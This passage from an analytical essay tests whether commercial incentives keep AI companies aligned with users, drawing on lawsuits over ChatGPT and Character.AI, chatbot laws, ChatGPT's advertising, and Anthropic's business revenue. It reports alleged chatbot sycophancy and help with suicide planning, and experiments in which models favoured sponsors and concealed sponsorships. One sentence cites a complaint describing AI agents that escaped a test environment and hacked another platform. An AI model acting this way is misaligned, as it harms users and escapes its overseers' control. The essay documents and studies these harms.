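The company auctioned its assets free of existing claims to the fullest extent bankruptcy law allows, and the winning bid rose to more than three times the opening cash offer. That is still a small fraction of what investors once thought the company was worth. But at least two buyers wanted to run the app after everything that had come out about it, which suggests they expect its users to stay.

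The case counts against the forecast on the Demand test, because revenue kept rising after the allegations became public, and on the Sufficiency test, because the company's main safety changes followed lawsuits and questions from regulators. On the Correction test, the company eventually barred minors from its central feature, but only a year after the first suit and with no sign that lost sales had forced it to. The case also counts against the forecast on the Reach test, because reporters and grieving families exposed faults that the company had failed to stop.

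## Lawsuits against OpenAI and laws on chatbots

Character.AI's revenue kept growing while families and regulators pressed the company to protect children. OpenAI is a harder test of whether the law pressures companies in ways that customers don't, because it had already withdrawn a faulty update within days without any lawsuit. Since August 2025, dozens of families and users, nine American states and British Columbia have sued OpenAI. California and New York have begun to regulate companion chatbots.

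No court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for a user's injury or death. Any legal pressure so far has therefore come from the cost of defending the cases and the fear of losing them.

### How to sue a chatbot company

Most of the families claim that ChatGPT is a defective product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for a defective design, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. In California, the person can argue either that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect or that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The best-known case against OpenAI includes the first argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

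In a petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the families' lawyers listed features they consider defective, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, sycophancy, and constant availability. Many customers like these features, so a claim of defective design can address a fault that customers reward by continuing to buy the product.

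The families also claim that OpenAI failed to warn them. A company can be liable for not warning users about a danger they wouldn't recognise if it knew or should have known about it. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Medical advice is a credence good, and by his account he learned that this advice was bad only when he fell ill.

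State governments mostly rely on laws against deceptive trade practices, which forbid businesses from misleading people about what they sell. Under these laws, an attorney general may only need to show that the company's safety claims were likely to mislead customers, and generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the courts agree, the families will be unable to rely on strict liability and will have to prove carelessness. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the judge in the Garcia case against Character.AI treated a chatbot as a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes courts that ask whether a particular feature works like a safety mechanism or some other ordinary product component, without deciding whether software in general is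 a product. A company may eventually win such a case, but only after handing over documents about its design decisions and internal testing.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), Adam began using ChatGPT for homework and gradually came to confide in it. His parents allege that it presented itself as the only one who understood him, discussed methods of suicide with him from January, and by April was helping him plan his death.

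The Raines say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The second number is ambiguous, since a message urging someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide. The flags matter more for the default-alignment forecast because, if the allegation is true, OpenAI's software had detected a danger that Adam's parents couldn't see, and the company let the conversations continue. The Raines note that OpenAI could stop conversations when users asked for copyrighted material.

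Lawyers for Adam Raine's parents have said they will prove that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market to make billions (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before Adam's death.

OpenAI replied in November that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and argued that he had broken its terms of use.

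Both sides could be describing the conversations accurately, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give dangerous help in another. The dispute is mainly about causation. A jury could decide that ChatGPT's design was defective and still find for OpenAI if it thought Adam would have died anyway.

### Proceeding 5431

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025 (Batt and Dinçer, 2025, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*). On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve California cases into Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, a procedure that puts similar lawsuits from different counties before one judge. OpenAI supported the plan, but the Raines opposed it. The plan delayed their lawsuit because Murphy paused every case until a new judge took over.

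First County Bank, which also opposed the plan, is suing OpenAI over the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to make the estate's case wait for the state courts.

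At a hearing in July 2026, lawyers said the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expects the litigation could last for years. The cases are now before Judge Ethan Schulman, who appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 cases and none had reached trial, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

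Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, brought one of the newest lawsuits against OpenAI. His son Mathias died in April 2026, aged 15, after conversations about Stoic philosophy in which, Habib alleges, ChatGPT romanticised death. OpenAI had introduced parental controls seven months before Mathias died, but parents have to turn them on, and Habib says his family "were not worried" about ChatGPT.

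Some of the people suing OpenAI were never its customers. In April 2026, families of those killed and injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February filed seven federal lawsuits against the company. They say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but didn't tell the police (Michigan Public, 2026).

Families suing OpenAI later alleged, more specifically, that its safety team recommended reporting the account and that officials responsible for public relations, including Chris Lehane, overrode the team, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. If the families are right, concern for reputation, which was forecast to make companies behave well, made OpenAI less careful and led it to keep a danger quiet.

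### Nine states

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, over ChatGPT's alleged safety risks. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate but coordinated suits. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify the main accusation as false claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states say that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as trustworthy while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

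The states cite sycophancy as evidence of intent, arguing that OpenAI made its models agreeable and had them imitate human emotion to increase use and build dependence. OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of its April 2025 update to paying too much attention to short-term approval. The states' account, if true, would be stronger evidence against the forecast, because the company would have flattered people on purpose for commercial reasons. The motive may matter less to a court, since a company can mislead customers about a product's safety whatever its reason for designing it that way.

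The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose financial penalties. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values. Few customers would demand that a company show this before developing such models.

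OpenAI answered that it has built protections for teenagers that many competitors lack. According to company figures reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. Readers can infer little from this average about the small group of heavy users who appear in the lawsuits.

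In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under California's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July and hacked another company's platform days before OpenAI found out. The groups are asking for court orders rather than compensation. The suit concerns harm to outsiders from systems that were not serving any customer at the time.

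### The social media precedent

Lawsuits against social media companies are further along and rest on similar theories. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million, including punitive damages, to a young woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to Meta's and YouTube's platforms as a child. A judge later refused to overturn the award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. K.G.M.'s case was the first of three test cases drawn from about 1,600 plaintiffs in a coordinated California proceeding like the one against OpenAI. A New Mexico jury also found against a social media company in March.

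The states' case against Meta was larger. More than 40 attorneys general sued in 2023, and Meta settled with nearly every state in August 2026, ending the trial. Levy reports that Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Meta's 2025 revenue was about $201 billion, so the payment equaled roughly a month of revenue.

This history fits badly with LeCun's 2019 claim that Facebook corrects bad side effects when they emerge. In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal research on Instagram's harm to some teenage girls. Meta made some changes in the following years, but it did not accept the states' terms until it was on trial, five years after the disclosure.

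The courts are also slow. K.G.M. sued in July 2023 and won 32 months later. If the Raines waited as long, their verdict would come in the spring of 2028. By then, OpenAI would have released many successors to the model Adam used.

Chatbot cases may be easier to win than these in one respect and harder in another. Social media companies can invoke a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, and K.G.M.'s lawyers had to avoid it by suing over the design of the platforms. ChatGPT writes its own messages, so that law is less likely to protect OpenAI. But many of the chatbot plaintiffs must prove that the product caused a suicide or a killing, and a jury may find this harder to accept than a claim that it caused addiction or depression.

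### New York, California and the Federal Trade Commission

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a person. Companies must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

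California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, a definition broad enough that it may include ChatGPT. It imposes these main duties:

- tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service
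- remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors
- report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The duties to minors apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. On the day he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companies from offering children companion chatbots that might foreseeably encourage self-harm. He said the stricter bill could lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products.

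Neither law prohibits sycophancy, so a chatbot that reminds users every three hours that it is software can still flatter them. This helps explain why the states suing OpenAI in 2026 relied on older consumer-protection laws, which cover any misleading claim.

Federal regulators have so far asked questions but not imposed duties. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. Such orders don't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but companies that receive them know that a regulator may later compare their answers with their conduct.

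### What OpenAI changed, and when

The table lists OpenAI's main protective changes beside the events that came before them.

| Date | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Reminders to take a break during long conversations | New York enacts its companion law (May); *The New York Times* reports on delusional users (June) |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI promises better crisis handling and parental controls | The Raines sue the same day |
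| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI announces that it will estimate users' ages | FTC inquiry (11 September); Matthew Raine testifies to a Senate subcommittee the same day |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls launch | The events above |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI reports better answers to users in distress | California enacts SB 243 (13 October) |
| 20 January 2026 | Age prediction begins to reach users | Seven new lawsuits (November); SB 243 takes effect (1 January) |
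| Late February 2026 | OpenAI tells Canada's government it will refer more threats to the police | Tumbler Ridge shooting (10 February) and press reports about the flagged account |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls | Florida sues (June); Meta settles with the states (August) |

OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT 34 days after the Raines sued, having allowed 13-year-olds to use it without them for more than two years. The short interval suggests that either the lawsuit sped up the work or OpenAI had already nearly finished it. Outsiders can't tell which, but in either case the company could have done it sooner. In its post of 26 August, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so it knew about that fault before any court had examined it.

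The Raines' lawsuit didn't cause the break reminders, because OpenAI introduced them three weeks before the suit. But legislators had been considering SB 243 since January 2025, and OpenAI may have expected the bill to pass or expected a lawsuit like the one against Character.AI. The timing therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI was responding to its conscience, its customers or its lawyers' advice.

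The later rows are weaker evidence than the early ones. By December 2026, proceeding 5431 contained 33 lawsuits filed over about 15 months, an average of one every two weeks. A change announced on a randomly chosen day would probably have come within a few weeks after some lawsuit or hearing, even though many of the lawsuits arrived in batches. The Tumbler Ridge row is more informative because OpenAI promised the change within about two weeks of the shooting, before any of the victims' families had sued. Embarrassment and pressure from Canadian ministers are more likely causes than the courts.

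Evidence about customers offers little support for a commercial explanation. In their petition, the families' lawyers cite OpenAI's claim of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. By October the company was claiming about 800 million, so the news of Adam Raine's death didn't visibly drive people away. That autumn, some adults complained that OpenAI had begun moving their emotional conversations to a more cautious model.

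OpenAI withdrew the flattering update in 2025 within days because users could see the fault and mocked it. The protections in the table mostly help children and people in crisis, who are a small share of users and seldom pay. Much of the pressure to protect them appears to have come from the law and the press. Only OpenAI's internal documents could show how much, and the lawsuits may make some of those documents public.

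### Is liability a market incentive?

Supporters of the forecast can reply that damages are a business expense, so a company that makes its chatbot safer to avoid lawsuits is still acting for profit. LeCun would probably agree, since he counts contracts, regulations and laws as parts of the objective that society sets for companies.

The reply is correct about motives, but it changes the forecast. In the repeat-purchase condition, expected damages make the careless product more expensive to sell. Once they at least equal the saving from carelessness (4 a month in the earlier example), the firm is careful even if no customer ever notices the fault. Courts and legislatures determine the size of those damages by deciding whether a chatbot is a product, what counts as proof of causation and who may sue, so a forecast that relies on damages has to predict those decisions.

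If each of the 33 lawsuits in San Francisco ended in a $6 million verdict, OpenAI would owe $198 million, or about 25 cents for each of its 800 million weekly users. A settlement the size of Meta's would cost it about $22.50 per user. Juries may award far more for a death than for addiction, but the comparison suggests that states can do more than individual families to change a company's incentives.

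Liability can also put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals aren't held liable. Levy reports that Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar measures soon after it settled, and OpenAI answered the eight states by asking for rules that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Both companies have an interest in saying this, but they are also describing the collective action problem that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identified in 2019. A company that asks for common rules concedes that customers won't reward it for bearing the cost of safety alone.

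The case counts against the forecast on the Demand test, because ChatGPT kept growing after the first lawsuit over a death. OpenAI did better on the Correction test, since it launched parental controls within five weeks of the Raines' suit. But the timing of its main protections for children counts against the forecast on the Sufficiency test. On the Reach test, the lawsuits concerned faults that customers couldn't see or didn't mind, and in these cases the pressure on OpenAI came mostly from the law.

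## Advertising in AI assistants

The states suing OpenAI accuse it of making ChatGPT agreeable to increase use. In February 2026, the company began earning money from that use more directly by showing ads beneath ChatGPT's answers. Unlike subscribers, who pay for a product that seems worth renewing, advertisers pay for people's attention and a chance to influence what they buy. Advertising also makes long sessions a source of revenue, as it did for Character.AI after its late move to ads. Under advertising, the forecast that commercial incentives would align AI with its users' interests holds only if users who pay nothing can still pressure the company to serve those interests.

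Subscriptions don't remove the problem, because people also renew out of habit or attachment, and they pay the same fee when they do. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 for subscribers who had grown fond of it. The most profitable subscribers are those who keep paying but hardly use the service. A firm that relies on subscriptions has a reason to make its product hard to give up, though less reason to prolong each conversation.

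### How ads came to ChatGPT

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recall that AI companies once described chat advertising as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", phrases OpenAI's Sam Altman used in 2024. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026), Altman declared a "code red" on 2 December 2025 and postponed advertising so that staff could improve ChatGPT. The delay fits the forecast, since OpenAI put the quality of its product ahead of new revenue, but it lasted only about six weeks.

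OpenAI announced the ads on 16 January 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) noted that Google had said two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would never influence answers, that it would label ads and keep them separate from answers, and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers. It also promised always to offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them.

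OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), only logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, the $8-a-month plan, would see them. Free users can opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages. The system chooses an ad by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads.

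Some of these commitments are firmer than others. OpenAI listed independent answers and private conversations among the things that "will always remain true". It tied other protections to the test period, including not showing ads to accounts that appear to belong to minors or placing them near health, mental health and politics. It said it would expand as its safeguards matured.

In January OpenAI also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. When it restated the same principle in February, it left out that promise and discussed making ads more relevant instead. Even the January promise did not cover whether users return daily, the measure on which, according to employees, the flattering version of GPT-4o had won its A/B test.

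### Anthropic's refusal

In *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's replies. In its main example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would look into causes such as stress or habits, while one with advertisers would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something.

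Anthropic objects even to ads that, like OpenAI's, are kept separate from the answer. It argues that such ads still give a company an incentive to keep people in the app, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that nobody yet understands well how the goals developers set for a model affect its behaviour, so the effect of an advertising goal would be hard to predict. It also argues that advertising tends to spread through a business once revenue targets depend on it.

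The pledge costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses. Anthropic could also reverse the pledge, and has promised only to be open about its reasons if it does. A model without advertisers can still be sycophantic, as Anthropic's own measurements of Claude showed.

### Meta's chats and Meta's rules

Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they saw on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chatted about hiking might then see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for ads. People could opt out only by not using the assistant. The policy did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South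 Korea.

This arrangement satisfies a rule like OpenAI's, since advertisers do not influence the chatbot's answers. But it gives Meta a reason to want long, revealing conversations, which is the incentive Anthropic warned about.

Two months earlier, Reuters had reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set standards for the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to produce false medical information. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

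People who had worked on the chatbots also told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. If so, his concern was engagement, though the report does not tie the rules directly to advertising revenue. Parents and children could not read the document, so customers had no chance to object to it.

Meta deleted the passages before any legislator had acted, so a threat to its reputation was enough to prompt the deletion. A senator opened an investigation the day after the article appeared, and ten days later 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety. Meta said only after these actions that it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers.

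### When the model works for the advertiser

OpenAI's promise of independent answers matters because, in experiments, models often follow an advertiser's instructions against the user's interests. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model favour airlines that paid commission. The user then asked the model to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

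Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

Wu and colleagues then varied the user's wealth and the airline's commission, to estimate how much weight each model gave to the two sides. They modelled the probability of recommending the sponsored flight as

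*P* = σ(*α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ)

Here *c*ₛ is the price of the sponsored flight, *c*ₙ the price of the other one, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function σ converts any number into a probability. Since the sponsored flight costs more, the middle term is negative, and it becomes more negative as the user gets poorer. A high *β* makes the model less likely to recommend the sponsored flight to users who can't afford the difference, while a high *γ* makes it more responsive to the company's commission.

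Most models responded more consistently to the user's wealth than to the commission, which is mildly reassuring. But most also had a high *α*, the baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight apart from either side's interests. Instructions to serve only the customer helped with many models but backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time under those instructions.

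The models did not lie about prices, durations or stops, but when they brought up a sponsored alternative to an airline the user had already chosen, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which recommended sponsored flights relatively rarely in the first experiment, did not mention it 98% of the time. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender to 71% of users with a relevant question.

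Users can defend themselves against sponsored recommendations with a short request, but a user who trusts the assistant has no reason to make one. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiments on ten open models and two from OpenAI, adding requests that a user without technical skill could type. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in the open models and to zero in OpenAI's.

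### What shoppers noticed

Salvi and colleagues tested whether people notice advertising in AI assistants. They secretly marked a fifth of the books in a large catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five leading models. A random choice would be a sponsored book 20% of the time.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any products, and which ones. The detection score in the table is the share of the products a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant had noticed nothing.

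| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

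The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. The persuasive models mostly worked by making the other books less appealing, either adding caveats or describing them in a flat sentence or two, which a label on the sponsored book does not reveal.

These results support OpenAI's decision to keep ads outside the answer, since a sponsored position alone had little effect. Persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 41 percentage points over random choice, compared with 7 for position. The decision would likely give up revenue, because an advertiser who pays for sales would pay much more for the kind of influence that OpenAI has ruled out.

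Hidden steering also keeps *d* low in the repeat-purchase condition, because few customers notice it. Only 15% of those who used the secretive chatbot reported any bias, even when asked. If each shopping session gave an independent 15% chance of noticing, someone who shopped ten times a month would have about an 80% chance of noticing at least once that month. The true figure is probably lower, because the same people are likely to miss the steering each time, and customers who do notice may not leave.

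Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and those whom the models had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed the scheme, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and hardly at all in the search group. Most of those who had kept the book before the disclosure still kept it afterward.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier experiment, found that disclosing ads can reduce users' trust. Its 179 participants used a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its replies. When the chatbot did not disclose the ads, participants found its replies more credible and helpful than those of a chatbot without ads. When it did, they found it less trustworthy and more intrusive, although about half still noticed no ads. The forecast needs users to favour companies that disclose their ads, and this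 experiment found the reverse.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) is more hopeful about the incentives. It argues that platforms able to describe how commercial influence enters their models' answers are better placed to keep users' trust, while those that cannot must either give up advertising or risk their reputations. This assumes that the influence eventually becomes known, but the paper itself points out that a model can shift emphasis and framing without displaying any sponsored product.

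### Did users leave?

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes an April 2025 survey of 48 people, in which 65% called ads in a chatbot's answers unacceptable and only 4% called them acceptable. The sample was very small, and the question was about ads inside answers, which OpenAI doesn't show. ChatGPT's users have judged the ads they were shown differently.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, four months before it began showing ads. It had more than 1 billion by the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and more than 1.2 billion on 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. By then more than 100,000 advertisers had used its advertising service, which covered 89 countries.

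Ads therefore caused no visible mass departure of users. Growth might still have been faster without them, and the total doesn't show how many people moved to a paid plan or a rival while new users replaced them. OpenAI reported in March that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users seldom dismissed them, and in August that its measures of trust remained strong. It gave no figures in either case. Users would also seldom dismiss ads they hardly noticed. A better test would randomly assign similar users to see ads or not and then compare them, but only OpenAI can run it.

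Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the seasonal peak may not last, and compares the $3 billion rate with the $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026.

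At the lower rate, ads earn OpenAI about 14 cents a month per weekly user. The average for people who see ads must be higher, but it is probably still far below the $8 a Go subscriber pays. Losing one free user over an ad costs OpenAI very little. Customers on its more expensive plans, whose cancellations could cost it more, never see the ads.

OpenAI also has a reason to seek more revenue from its ads. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone* reports that in April the company expected $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026. Its annualized ad revenue reached $1 billion only at the end of August. Even if that rate had been $1 billion from launch through August, $2 billion from September through November, and $3 billion in December, the year's total would be about $1.3 billion.

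By August most ad campaigns paid per click or used bidding aimed at a result such as a sale, so OpenAI now earns more when an ad changes what someone does. The company also plans "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT.

No breach of the promise about answers appears to have come to light, but outsiders would struggle to find one. Salvi and colleagues note that such a system is hard to audit without access to its instructions and logs. OpenAI's ad labels are also not entirely voluntary, since American law already forbids deceptive advertising, and Wu and colleagues think a chatbot that concealed a sponsorship could break it.

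The case is weak evidence against the forecast on the Demand test. People who said they disliked ads in chatbots kept using one that had them, though OpenAI's ads are of a milder kind. Meta only partly passes the Correction test, because it withdrew its rules on children within weeks of a reporter's questions but had earlier approved them. Its wider changes came after legislators and attorneys general had intervened, which matters for the Sufficiency test. The Reach test counts most clearly against the forecast. Most shoppers could not tell they were being steered, so only OpenAI's own restraint and the law protect ChatGPT's answers from advertisers.

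## Business customers and coding agents

Few of the shoppers in Salvi's experiment noticed that a chatbot was steering them. A company that buys AI for its programmers or help desk can evaluate the product much more easily. It can test several models on its own work before it pays, see which tasks fail, and switch to a rival. Among products that use language models, business software is therefore the strongest case for the default-alignment forecast.

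### Why a company is a stricter customer

Programmers can check work especially quickly, so Kolter's inequality is easy to satisfy in programming. Automated tests can run in seconds or minutes, so even a model that often fails can save time, and programmers discover many of its failures the same day.

Companies also use a model far more than one person does. Suppose 2% of an agent's jobs contain a serious fault, and customers carefully check one job in twenty. A person who assigns 20 jobs a month has about a 2% chance of finding a fault that month, while a company that assigns 1,000 has a 63% chance. In the earlier subscription example, a firm that fears being overtaken must charge about 215 for honesty to pay if it sells to the individual, but only about 21 if it sells to the company. This calculation assumes that customers leave after finding one fault, which is too strict, since companies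 also tolerate some mistakes from their human staff.

A business is also responsible for what its AI does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government, which cited works that do not exist. Such losses give businesses a reason to demand better AI from their suppliers. But part of that reason comes from the law, which makes the Sufficiency test harder to apply.

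Even expert buyers can misjudge a product when they can inspect all of its output. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tools made them 19% slower, but they believed they had been about 20% faster and would have recommended the tools on that basis. METR has since said that newer tools probably do save time.

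The company that pays for a product may also have different interests from the person who uses it. A travel company might consider a model reliable if it steers travellers towards sponsored flights, as most models did in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Business demand protects users only to the extent that harm to them also hurts the buyer, as when an employer's own programmers get bad code.

### What Anthropic's filing shows

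Anthropic provides the best figures on business demand, because it sells mostly to companies and had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion in the share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An amended filing added third-quarter results. The table uses figures from *Anthropic*, by the investment-research site Sacra.

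| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | not given |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% |

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier. Press coverage in June, such as MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, put business clients' share of revenue at more than 80%. The amended filing instead divides revenue by customer spending. More than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months supplied 74% of the total, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

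A large customer therefore spent about $2.2 million a year on average and a small one about $230, so losing one large account costs Anthropic as much as losing about 9,500 small ones. OpenAI loses very little when a free ChatGPT user leaves. Klein and Leffler's mechanism depends on customers whose departure would cost the seller a lot of money, and Anthropic has thousands of them.

Those customers can also leave easily. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that usage-based charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers have made no multiyear commitment. A company that dislikes the work can therefore cut its spending the same day. Instead, existing customers as a group spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%.

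Charging by use creates a problem like the engagement problem in consumer apps, because an agent that takes more steps to finish a job brings in more money. Competition seems to have limited this. Anthropic told investors that its Claude Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

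### Safety as an attraction and a liability

According to Rijo's account of the filing, Anthropic says businesses choose Claude partly because it built the model to follow written rules on safety and honesty. None of the revenue figures shows how many customers came for that and how many came for better code.

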